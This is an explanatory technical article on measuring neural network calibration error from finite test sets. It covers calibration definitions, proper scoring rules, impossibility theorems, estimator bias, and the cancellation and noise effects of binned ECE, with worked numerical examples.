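# Estimating neural network calibration from finite data

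## What does it mean for a model's probabilities to be calibrated?

A model's probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. A neural network classifier sorts inputs into classes and usually attaches a probability to the class it picks. Suppose a network labels a large set of photographs and gives 100 of its answers a probability of 0.8. If the network is calibrated, about 80 of those answers are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) introduces the idea with the same arithmetic. If only 65 of the 100 answers were right, the network would be overconfident, and if 90 were right, it would be underconfident.

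A frequency can only be measured over a group of cases, because a single photograph either shows a dog or doesn't. The 100 photographs above form a group only because they share a score, and in practice inputs rarely do. A network computes its score to many digits, so one photograph gets 0.8013 and the next 0.7968. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* describes the forecast values of machine-learning classifiers as typically all different. Measuring a frequency therefore requires pooling inputs with different scores, and the definition of calibration doesn't specify how to pool them.

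People care about calibration because they act on predicted probabilities. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one in the rain. If this person knows the true probability of rain, the best rule is to carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 0.1. If they know only a forecast, the same rule is still best as long as the forecast is calibrated.

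### The calibration function and the true error

Take a yes-or-no outcome first. X is the input. The label Y is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score s = f(X) is the probability that the model f gives to Y = 1. The calibration function is

η(s) = E[Y | f(X) = s],

the true frequency of the outcome among all cases with score s. "All cases" means the whole population that the data come from, not just the test set. A model is perfectly calibrated if η(s) = s for every score it gives. The true calibration error is the average size of the gap. Writing S for the score of a randomly drawn input, the common versions are:

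- L1: E|η(S) − S|
- squared: E[(η(S) − S)²]
- general Lp, for p ≥ 1: (E|η(S) − S|^p)^(1/p)

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) mainly uses p = 2, which gives the square root of the mean squared gap. Larger values of p give more weight to large gaps, and as p goes to infinity only the largest gap counts. For a given model, the Lp error never falls as p rises, so figures published with different p are not comparable.

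A model with three possible scores makes the sums easy:

| Score s | Share of inputs | True frequency η(s) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The L1 error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.09. The squared error is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.013, so the L2 error is about 0.114. The largest gap is 0.2. The mean score is 0.46 and the outcome happens in 47% of cases. These averages are close because the low scores are too low and the high scores are too high, so the errors nearly cancel. Comparing only the averages would miss nearly all of the miscalibration.

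Someone filled in the η column here by hand, but nobody can do that for a real network, and the network's scores come from a formula that doesn't use frequencies. The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the largest of these values is the usual score for the network's answer. Softmax guarantees only that the values are positive and add up to one. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns a single logit into a score.

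Language models apply softmax to their whole vocabulary at every step, so the probability of the token "B" (a token is a word or a piece of one) can serve as the score for answer B on a multiple-choice question. One can also ask the model how sure it is and take the score from its reply, such as "90% sure". That figure is generated text and may not match the token probabilities. The definition of η covers all of these because it uses only a score and an outcome.

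### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the model outputs a vector of scores, and calibration can be defined in several ways. Top-label calibration uses only the highest score. Among inputs whose highest score is 0.6, the network's answer should be right 60% of the time. Class-by-class calibration applies to each class separately, so among inputs with a score of 0.3 for class 2, 30% should belong to class 2. Full-vector calibration groups inputs by the entire vector and requires the class frequencies in each group to equal that vector.

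In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) built a small three-class model that distinguishes the last version of calibration from the other two. The model outputs each of six score vectors equally often. The middle column below lists the true class frequencies for each vector, and the right-hand column changes two rows to make a second case. All entries are percentages.

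| Scores for classes 1, 2, 3 | True frequencies | Altered frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 60 | 20, 20, 60 | 20, 20, 60 |
| 10, 60, 30 | 0, 70, 30 | 20, 50, 30 |
| 30, 10, 60 | 20, 20, 60 | 20, 20, 60 |
| 30, 60, 10 | 40, 50, 10 | 40, 50, 10 |
| 60, 10, 30 | 70, 0, 30 | 70, 0, 30 |
| 60, 30, 10 | 50, 40, 10 | 70, 20, 10 |

In the altered column, the highest score is always 60%, and the six hit rates (60, 50, 60, 50, 70 and 70%) average 60%, so the model is top-label calibrated. But class 1 occurs 70% of the time when its score is 60%, and class 2 occurs 50% of the time when its score is 60%, so the model is not calibrated class by class. In the middle column, it is. For example, class 1 has a score of 60% in the last two rows, where its frequencies are 70% and 50%, which average 60%. The same averaging works for every class and score. Yet none of the six score vectors matches its true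 frequencies. The absolute gaps across the classes add up to 20 percentage points in every row, so the full-vector L1 error is 0.2, while the top-label and class-by-class errors are exactly zero.

In general, full-vector calibration implies both class-by-class and top-label calibration, but neither of these implies full-vector calibration, as *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) also points out. Class-by-class calibration doesn't guarantee top-label calibration either. In *Classifier Calibration*, a survey of the field, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) give a rare case where the first holds and the second fails, because the highest score is 0.4 on 20 inputs and only 7 of the answers are right. They also call the three versions equivalent when there are two classes, which is not quite correct. Suppose a model gives "rain" 0.8 on half of all days and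 is right on 90% of them, and gives "dry" 0.8 on the other half and is right on 70%. It is right on 80% of days overall, so it passes the top-label condition, but it fails the other two.

Many papers call the top-label version "confidence calibration". Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, reserve "top-label" for a stricter condition, which groups inputs by the predicted class as well as by its score. They do this because a patient told "disease D, probability 0.6" wants to know about people who were told the same thing, not about everyone who was told 0.6 for any disease. They give the example of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. When the network's highest score was between 0.5 and 0.6, its accuracy was close to the mean score of 0.545. Within that group, however, it was right about 20% of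 the time when it predicted class 1 and about 90% of the time when it predicted class 8.

Full-vector calibration would catch all of this, but Gupta and Ramdas regard it as infeasible to verify with even four or five classes, because so few inputs have similar probability vectors. Most published figures are for the top label, using the weaker definition that ignores which class it is. If Y now means "the answer is correct" and s is the highest score, the problem is binary again and every formula above applies unchanged.

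### Proper scores and recalibration

Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that always predicts the base rate, the overall frequency of the outcome, is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about any particular case.

Statisticians have known this for a long time; DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call such a forecaster "clearly useless". Their way of comparing forecasters relies on proper scores. A loss is proper if, for an outcome with true probability q, the expected loss is lowest when the report is q, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The best-known example is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the average of

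(s − y)²

over the cases, with y the observed label. If the true probability is q, its expected value is (s − q)² + q(1 − q), and that is smallest at s = q. Log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is strictly proper too, and developers train most neural classifiers on it.

Now put η(s) in place of q and average over the scores:

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − η(S))²] + E[η(S)(1 − η(S))].

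The first term is the squared calibration error. The second, the refinement term, is small when the model sorts cases into groups where the outcome almost always or almost never happens. The Brier score is 0.013 + 0.219 = 0.232 for the three-score model above and 0 + 0.249 = 0.249 for a constant score of 0.47, the base rate. The miscalibrated model therefore has the better (lower) Brier score, and most users would rightly prefer it. The total is easy to estimate by averaging (s − y)² over a test set, but estimating the two terms separately requires knowing η, which is the difficulty described at the beginning.

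Recalibration means passing a model's scores through a fitted function to bring them closer to observed frequencies. The ideal function is η. Replacing the scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 with 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 would remove the calibration term and leave a Brier score of 0.219. Since η is unknown, practitioners fit a simpler function on labelled data held back from training. The most popular choice for neural networks is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number. This keeps the classes in the same order, so classification accuracy is unchanged, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

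Temperature scaling fits a single number, which limits the miscalibration it can correct. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) applied it to a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested the calibration of the result. At the 1% level, the test did not reject top-label calibration (p = 0.017) but did reject class-by-class calibration (p < 0.0001).

### From rain forecasts to neural networks

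Meteorologists were comparing probabilities with frequencies a century ago. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table, published by Cleve Hallenbeck in 1920, that groups 123 rain forecasts into bands of ten percentage points. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. Brier proposed his score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because he worried that existing verification schemes gave forecasters a reason to "play the system" and forecast something other than what they believed. His version sums over both classes, so it runs from 0 to 2. Ten actual forecasts scored 0.19, while forecasting 0.3 every time, the share of those occasions with rain, would have scored 0.42.

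The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into the uncertainty of the base rate, minus a term for how well the forecasts separate cases, plus the calibration term. For the three-score model, that is 0.249 − 0.030 + 0.013. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that every strictly proper score can be split into calibration and refinement.

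In 2015 Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht proposed the estimate now known as expected calibration error, which groups scores into bins and compares the mean score with the observed frequency in each. In 2017 Guo and colleagues used it and reported that modern networks were badly calibrated, although a 2005 study had found neural networks well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues first compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes. LeNet, an old five-layer network, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Miscalibration grew with depth and width in their experiments, though they did not claim that size was the cause. According to *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), newer architectures have only partly corrected the overconfidence.

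### Bias, variance and consistency

All these findings about networks are based on estimates. An estimator is a rule that computes an estimate of an unknown quantity, here the true calibration error, from a finite sample. Applying the rule to many test sets of the same size would give different estimates. The bias is the average estimate minus the true value, and the variance is the mean squared distance of the estimates from their average. An estimator is consistent if its estimates converge to the true value as the sample grows.

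An estimator of calibration error can be biased but consistent. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss of a fair coin, so its true calibration error is zero. A tester tosses the coin 100 times and reports the absolute difference between the frequency of heads and 0.5. The frequency usually misses 0.5 by a few percentage points, and the absolute value counts misses in either direction as positive. The reported error therefore averages about 0.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Because the true error is zero, the whole average is bias. With 10,000 tosses the bias falls to about 0.004, and it approaches zero as the number of tosses grows.

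The coin is an easy case because every toss has the same score. A network's scores are nearly all different, and Berta and colleagues describe the standard binned estimate for networks as biased and inconsistent.

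## Why can no finite test set reveal the exact calibration error?

The true calibration error averages the gap |η(s) − s| over the model's scores, and a test set contains scores and labels but no values of η. Four premises together rule out recovering the error from the data alone:

1. The error depends on η at every score the model gives.
2. A label is 0 or 1, so one case gives very little information about η at its score. Measuring η(0.8013) takes many cases with a score of exactly 0.8013.
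3. A network's scores are nearly all different, so most scores in a test set come with a single label.
4. The definition doesn't connect η at one score with η at the next. η(0.8013) could be 1 while η(0.8014) is 0.

If all four hold, a perfectly calibrated model and a badly miscalibrated one can produce test data that nobody could tell apart.

### Two worlds that produce the same data

Suppose a model's scores are uniform on [0, 1]. In world A, each label is independently 1 with probability η(s) = s, where s is the model's score, so the model is perfectly calibrated.

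In world B, someone cuts the interval into N tiny cells before any data exist and tosses one coin per cell, which gives 1 with probability s for a cell at score s. Every case that ever lands in the cell gets that label. η is therefore 1 in some cells and 0 in the others, and never anything in between. Near a score s, a share s of the cells have label 1 and a gap of 1 − s, and the remaining share 1 − s have label 0 and a gap of s. The average gap there is

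s(1 − s) + (1 − s)s = 2s(1 − s),

and averaging this over all scores from 0 to 1 gives a true error of about 1/3.

Suppose a tester has 10,000 cases. If no two of them share a cell, each label in world B is an independent coin flip that gives 1 with probability s, exactly as in world A. Only a shared cell could help the tester tell the worlds apart, because two cases in one cell always have the same label in world B but sometimes have different labels in world A. There are about 50 million pairs of cases, and each pair shares a cell with probability 1/N. With N = 10 billion, the chance that at least one pair shares a cell is about 0.005.

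No estimator can therefore work well in both worlds. Suppose an estimator works well in world A, returning a value below 0.1 on 99% of test sets. It must then also return a value below 0.1 on at least 98.5% of test sets from world B, averaged over the cells' coin flips, even though the true calibration error there is about 1/3.

A larger test set can solve the problem for a given N, but not for a much larger N. A million test cases would contain about 50 pairs that share a cell, enough to recognise world B, but with N = 10¹⁶ even one such pair would again be very unlikely. In general, the two worlds look alike when N is much larger than n², where n is the number of test cases. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) finds the same threshold in the related problem of giving confidence intervals for the true frequency at each of M equally likely inputs without assuming anything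 about the data. The intervals can shrink when M is far below n², but they stay wide with any method when M is far above it.

A familiar setting produces the same kind of η as the contrived World B. Suppose every photograph has one correct label and a score that no other photograph shares. Then only one photograph has score s, so η(s) is its label and the gap |η(s) − s| is |Y − s|. The true calibration error is therefore the mean absolute error, E|Y − S|. If 100 photographs have distinct scores close to 0.8, and the model is right on 80 of them, the literal definition gives an error of about 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Rounding every score to 0.8 would reduce the error to zero.

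In this setting, a test set gives a good estimate of the calibration error, since averaging |y − s| is easy. But few people would want to measure this error, because it counts even justified uncertainty as error and is zero only if the model gives every case a score of 0 or 1 and is always right. The tester would also have to know that the setting applies, because the mean absolute error is about 1/3 in world A too, where the true calibration error is zero.

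### Proofs of impossibility

Kumar and colleagues prove that binning can miss large calibration errors. For any fixed set of bins and any continuous model that maps [0, 1] one-to-one onto [0, 1], they construct a data distribution for which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. All the scores lie very close to 0.5. Within each bin, the label is 1 for the lower scores and 0 for the higher ones, with the cutoff chosen so that the share of 1s equals the bin's mean score. This makes the binned error 0, but η is 0 or 1 at every score, so every score differs from η by about 0.5.

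An infinite test set wouldn't help here, because the bins stay the same, but finer bins would. That leaves open whether a better method could always succeed. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows that none can. It proves that, for any number of cases, a test that raises a false alarm on a calibrated model with probability at most α misses some miscalibrated models with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if η is continuous and the true error is at least 0.05. (The paper gives this error as 0.1 because it adds up the errors of both classes.) With α = 0.05, the test misses at least 95% of the time in the worst case, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random on 5% of test sets.

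The proof starts from world A and adds waves. For scores between 1/4 and 3/4, the i-th alternative has

η(s) = s + √(s(1 − s)/3) · sin(2πi(s − 1/4)),

so the model is too low on one side of each crossing and too high on the other. Every wave produces a true error of about 0.09, however fast it oscillates. A tester who knew the frequency i could look for that wave and would find it with enough data. But the tester doesn't know i, and each wave is uncorrelated with all the others, so looking for the wrong one finds nothing. If nature picks one of M waves at random, the ratio of the likelihood of the data under this mixture to their likelihood under world A has a variance of

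((13/12)ⁿ − 1) / M.

The first factor grows quickly with n, but M can grow faster. When M is large enough, the ratio is nearly always close to 1, so the data can't distinguish the two hypotheses. With 100 cases and α = 0.05, about 1.2 million waves are enough to make the miss rate at least 90%.

In this result, the wave is chosen after the sample size n is fixed. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) describes the error as persisting "even with infinite data", which is too strong, because for any one fixed η, an estimator whose bins narrow slowly enough as the data grow will converge to the true error. However, no sample size guarantees that the estimate is close for every η. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) likewise states that, without assumptions on the data, no estimator of the calibration error is consistent uniformly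 over all distributions.

Finite data can expose miscalibration but can't rule it out. If a model gives scores near 0.8 to thousands of cases and is right on 60% of them, we can conclude that it is miscalibrated without assuming anything about η. Lee and colleagues likewise control their test's false alarms without assuming smoothness.

A related theorem, from *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020), concerns guaranteeing calibration rather than measuring it. The guarantee is that, for every data distribution and every starting model, a new case's score is within ε of its true frequency with probability at least 1 − α, and that ε shrinks to zero as the data grow. A recalibration method can offer this only if the resulting model has at most countably many different outputs, meaning they could be written in a list, even an endless one. Histogram binning,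 which replaces every score in a bin with the frequency observed there, can offer the guarantee, but temperature scaling can't because it normally produces a continuous range of scores.

The proof turns the guarantee into a confidence interval, since a score within ε of η(s) gives an interval of width 2ε that contains η(s). *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) had already shown that the width of such intervals can't shrink to zero when no single input has positive probability. This is because a method that works in every world must work in world B, where η is the label itself. Its intervals must therefore contain the label about as often as they are guaranteed to contain η. If the labels are fair coin tosses, no method can predict them, so a 90% guarantee forces at least 80% of the intervals to stretch from 0 to 1.

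### Why no estimator is unbiased

A separate difficulty remains even when every case has the same score. Berta and colleagues consider a model that always gives 0.5, as in the coin example above. If θ is the true probability that Y = 1, the true calibration error is |θ − 1/2|. They show that no estimator of this error is unbiased for every θ, whatever the sample size.

With one toss, an estimator returns some number t₀ after a 0 and some number t₁ after a 1. Its average is t₀(1 − θ) + t₁θ, which is a straight line in θ. The target |θ − 1/2| is V-shaped, and no straight line matches a V. With n tosses only the number of 1s matters, and an estimator that returns t_j after j of them has the average

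Σ_j t_j · C(n, j) · θ^j (1 − θ)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) counts the orders in which j of the n tosses can give 1. This is a polynomial in θ of degree at most n. Polynomials are smooth everywhere, and the V has a corner at θ = 1/2, so the two can't agree for all θ. Berta and colleagues trace the underlying fact to a 1946 paper by Paul Halmos.

The squared error, (θ − 1/2)², is a polynomial of degree 2, so this argument does not apply to it, and it has an unbiased estimator with two or more tosses. That estimator must sometimes be negative, because it must average zero for a calibrated model, and values that are never negative average zero only if they are all zero. Any estimator that is never negative and sometimes positive is therefore too high on average for a calibrated model.

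This bias is a much milder problem than the one in the two-worlds example, because it shrinks as the number of tosses grows. Even 10,000 cases from world B leave the calibration error almost completely undetermined.

### Which premise each way out gives up

**Finitely many scores.** If a model gives only a few different scores, a test set can contain many labels at each one, and η can be estimated as an ordinary frequency. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, states more generally that confidence intervals for true frequencies can shrink with more data when inputs are discrete, but not when no single input has positive probability. The scores also have to repeat often enough. Computers produce only finitely many scores, but ordinary 32-bit numbers take about 8.4 million values between 0.5 and 1, so in practice the model's output has to be rounded or binned.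 The result is the calibration error of the rounded model, and the original model's error may be much larger, as it was in the example of the 100 photographs near 0.8.

If η is smooth enough that it can't change much between neighbouring scores, cases with similar scores can stand in for cases with the same score. This drops the premise that η at one score is unrelated to η at the next. Kumar and colleagues say that nobody can verify such an assumption in practice. Ciosek and colleagues avoid the assumption by adding random noise to each score before the model reports it. With noise of bandwidth h, the slope of the new calibration function is at most 1/(2h), whatever the original function looked like, so h = 0.01 caps the slope at 50. In world B with 10 billion cells, noise of that size would blend about 100 million cells at each score. The new η would be close to s, and the true error would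 fall from about 1/3 to nearly zero. The noise makes the error measurable by changing the model, and in this case it changes the error far more than it changes the scores.

One can instead assume monotonicity, meaning that a higher score never comes with a lower true frequency. η then never decreases and stays between 0 and 1, so its total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls, is at most 1. In world B the total variation is more than 3 billion. Ciosek and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because training pushes a classifier to give higher scores to positive cases, and they derive upper bounds on the calibration error from it. They also point out that no finite sample can verify a limit on total variation, even if it includes the exact values of η at the sampled scores.

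The remaining option is to estimate something other than the average of |η(s) − s|. One alternative is the distance to calibration, the smallest average change to a model's scores that would make it perfectly calibrated. In world B, merging neighbouring cells changes the scores very little and leaves the model almost perfectly calibrated. The distance is therefore close to zero in both worlds, so it no longer matters that the data can't distinguish them. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes rankECE, another quantity that can be estimated from finite samples. The values of these measures are not estimates of the true calibration error.

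### The detection limit for smooth calibration functions

Smoothness makes detection possible, but the data requirements can still be heavy. Lee and colleagues measure it with Hölder smoothness, which has an exponent that they call s. In this subsection s is that exponent and not a score. Let g be the difference between the calibration function and the score. For s up to 1, the condition is

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L |x − y|^s

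for all scores x and y and some constant L. With s = 1, the slope of g is at most L. Larger values of s put the same kind of condition on the derivatives of g, so with s = 2 the slope itself can't change faster than at rate L.

They prove that no test can reliably detect errors much smaller than

n^(−2s/(4s + K − 1)),

where n is the number of test cases and K the number of classes, with calibration defined on the full vector of scores. The true limit is this expression times a constant that depends on s, L, K and the error rates one is willing to accept. Nobody knows the constant in practice, so the values below show how the limit changes with n. They are not thresholds to apply to a real model.

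| Test cases n | K = 2, s = 1 | K = 2, s = 2 | K = 10, s = 1 | K = 10, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.046 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.17 | 0.067 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.039 |

Ratios within a column don't depend on the constant. With s = 1, halving the detectable error takes about 5.7 times as many cases for two classes and about 90 times as many for ten. If all cases had the same score, it would take four times as many. Lee and colleagues also built a test that achieves this rate when the scores are spread fairly evenly, so the limit can't be made stricter. The same limit applies to estimators, because one that was always accurate to within less than half of some error could detect that error by checking whether its estimate exceeded half of it.

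The ten-class columns show why full-vector calibration is rarely measured well. Top-label calibration involves only two outcomes, a correct or an incorrect top prediction, so the two-class columns apply to it regardless of how many classes the model has.

### Are real networks this badly behaved?

The impossibility proof may have little to do with practice because it relies on world B, where the true frequency jumps between 0 and 1 billions of times as the score rises. Nobody expects a real network to behave this way.

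Lee and colleagues argue that η should be smooth for image classifiers. A photograph is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the score is one number, so a continuous network can't give every possible photograph its own score. The photographs with a score of exactly 0.8013 form a large surface in that space. Even if each photograph has one correct label, η(0.8013) is the share of the surface where the network's answer is correct, weighted by how common the photographs are. A small change in the score moves the surface slightly, so the share should change gradually.

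This works only if the network is sufficiently differentiable, which they think is true of common architectures, and the region of inputs belonging to each class has a reasonably regular boundary. They call the condition on the boundaries "essentially unverifiable", though plausible for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They present all this as a rough argument, not a theorem.

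The surface argument does answer the example in which every photograph had its own score. The example treats the population as a finite collection of photographs, while the surface argument treats it as a continuous range of possible ones. The same network can have a literal calibration error of 0.32 if the population is finite and close to zero if it is continuous. Most people who ask whether a network is calibrated probably have something like the continuous population in mind. I see no way for a test set to decide between the two views.

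 The choice comes from outside the data.

The surface argument is weaker for other kinds of input. Lee and colleagues expect smoothness to fail badly for models with obvious jumps, such as decision trees trained on discrete features. Language models also take discrete input, since a prompt is a string of tokens. If every question in a benchmark has one right answer and a score that no other question shares, the surface argument does not rule out η being 0 or 1 at each score.

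Even if η is smooth, a large calibration error can go undetected when L is unknown. Suppose the true frequency differs from the score by a sine wave with amplitude 0.1 and period 0.01. The wave is infinitely differentiable, and the average absolute gap is about 0.064. But if the scores are evenly spread, each bin of width 0.05 covers five full periods, so the positive and negative gaps within it cancel.

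## What does the standard binned estimate measure?

The binned ECE (expected calibration error) is the calibration figure that most papers report. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into M bins and put each test case into the bin that contains its score.
2. In each bin b, compute the mean score s̄_b and the observed frequency ȳ_b, the share of cases with label 1.
3. Take the absolute gap between the two.
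4. Average the gaps over the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the cases.

With n test cases, n_b of them in bin b, the formula is

binned ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |ȳ_b − s̄_b|.

Here is an invented example with 200 cases and five bins:

| Bin | Cases | Mean score | Observed frequency | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
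| 0.4–0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.030 |
| 0.8–1 | 60 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.024 |

The last column adds up to a binned ECE of 0.074.

A reliability diagram plots the same numbers as one point per bin, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. Here the two lowest bins lie above it and the two highest lie below, so the low scores are too low and the high scores too high. The binned ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. The diagram shows the direction of each gap, which the ECE discards, but it doesn't show how many cases each bin contains unless the author adds a histogram.

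The formula doesn't specify how to draw the bins. Equal-width bins, as in the table, divide the range of scores into intervals of the same length. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of cases, so they are narrower where scores are more common. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins and only the highest score for each input. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) describes 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice. The choice matters because networks tend to give scores close to 1. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) reports that one or two equal-width bins typically contribute most of the ECE.

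### Gaps of opposite sign cancel inside a bin

With unlimited test data, the binned ECE converges to what the last section called the binned error. This is never larger than the true calibration error. Kumar and colleagues prove it with Jensen's inequality, which in this case means that the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. For any bin b,

|E[Y − S | S in b]| = |E[η(S) − S | S in b]| ≤ E[|η(S) − S| | S in b].

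Multiplying by the probability of each bin and adding up gives the binned error on the left and the true error on the right.

The two sides are equal if η(s) − s never changes sign within a bin. Binning therefore doesn't understate the calibration error of a model that is overconfident at every score, however wide the bins are. It understates the error only when a bin mixes scores that are too high with scores that are too low.

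Nixon and colleagues give an extreme case. A model answers 450 questions wrong, each with a score of 0.52, and 550 questions right, each with a score of 0.58. With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. The mean score is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. With 15 bins, a boundary at 0.533 separates the two groups, and the ECE of the same answers is 0.465.

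A single bin allows the most cancellation, and the error is then the difference between the mean score and the overall frequency. For the 200 cases in the table, this is 0.614 − 0.58 = 0.034. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove an inequality that amounts to the same lower bound: the true error is at least the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy.

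Splitting existing bins never lowers the binned error, as Kumar and colleagues also show. Using more bins can lower it, however, if the old boundaries are not kept. In an example from *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, η(s) − s alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 for 25 full cycles. With equal bins across the range of scores, the binned L1 error is 0.04 for 10 bins, 0 for 25 bins because each covers exactly one cycle, and the true value of 0.2 for 50 bins.

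### Sampling noise adds up

Real test sets are finite, which pushes the estimate in the other direction. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the estimate counts chance differences between frequency and mean score in every bin as error, just as with the fair coin in the first section.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for a perfectly calibrated model with uniform scores and M equal bins:

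1. In a bin near score s, the gap is the average of n_b differences y − s, each with mean 0 and variance s(1 − s). Its standard deviation is therefore about √(s(1 − s)/n_b).
2. If the gap is roughly normal, its average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation.
3. Each bin holds about n/M cases, so the average absolute gap is about 0.80 · √(s(1 − s)) · √(M/n).
4. Averaging over the bins replaces √(s(1 − s)) with its mean over the interval from 0 to 1, which is π/8, or about 0.39.

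The result is the noise floor:

√(2/π) · (π/8) · √(M/n) ≈ 0.31 · √(M/n).

| Test cases n | 5 bins | 15 bins | 50 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0.157 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.022 |

A perfectly calibrated model tested on 200 cases with the usual 15 bins gets an ECE of about 0.086 on average. The worked example uses five bins, so its ECE of 0.074 should be compared with a baseline of about 0.05. A later section explains how to decide whether such a difference is real.

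*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* gives an exact result for the squared version of the estimate, without using a normal approximation. For uniform scores and M equal-width bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an average squared error of M/(6n), times a factor that is very close to 1 when n is much larger than M. The square root is about 0.41 · √(M/n), which depends on M and n in the same way.

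The floor also depends on the score distribution. Suppose a calibrated model's scores are uniform between 0.9 and 1, and the test set has 1,000 cases. Fifteen equal-width bins put all the cases into the top two bins, and the floor is about 0.008. Fifteen equal-mass bins divide the same cases into 15 groups, and the floor is about 0.020. Changing only the binning rule would therefore more than double the ECE, even though the model is calibrated.

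Equal-width bins can be noisier than equal-mass bins. In the squared version, every occupied bin adds about s(1 − s)/n to the noise, however few cases it holds. A few low scores scattered over nearly empty equal-width bins can therefore add more noise than the thousands of cases near 1. Roelofs and colleagues used the L2 version in simulations with scores and calibration functions fitted to real image classifiers, and found that equal-mass bins were consistently less biased.

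They also simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose scores followed those of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Over a million simulated test sets of 200 cases, estimates with 15 equal-width bins were systematically large, even though the true error was zero. The bias grew as the true error shrank. Noise rarely changes the sign of a large gap in a bin, so upward and downward errors average out, whereas noise in either direction raises the estimate when the true gap is near zero. The binned ECE is therefore least reliable for recalibrated models, which researchers most often use it to compare.

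### More bins reduce cancellation but increase noise

The table shows both errors by comparing two models that give the same scores, spread uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, the true frequency is 0.1 above the score between 0.2 and 0.3, 0.1 below it between 0.3 and 0.4, and so on in alternation, so its true calibration error is 0.1. The entries for 1,000 cases are average ECEs, calculated with the normal approximation except in the last row, where every bin holds exactly one case.

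| Bins between 0.2 and 0.8 | Miscalibrated, unlimited data | Miscalibrated, 1,000 cases | Calibrated, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.041 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 0.124 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

With three bins, the two models look the same because the miscalibration cancels. With 1,000 bins, they look nearly the same because each gap is |y − s| for a single case, which is large for any model with scores in the middle of the range. Six or twelve bins work well here, but choosing them requires knowing roughly how often η(s) − s changes sign, which nobody knows for a real network.

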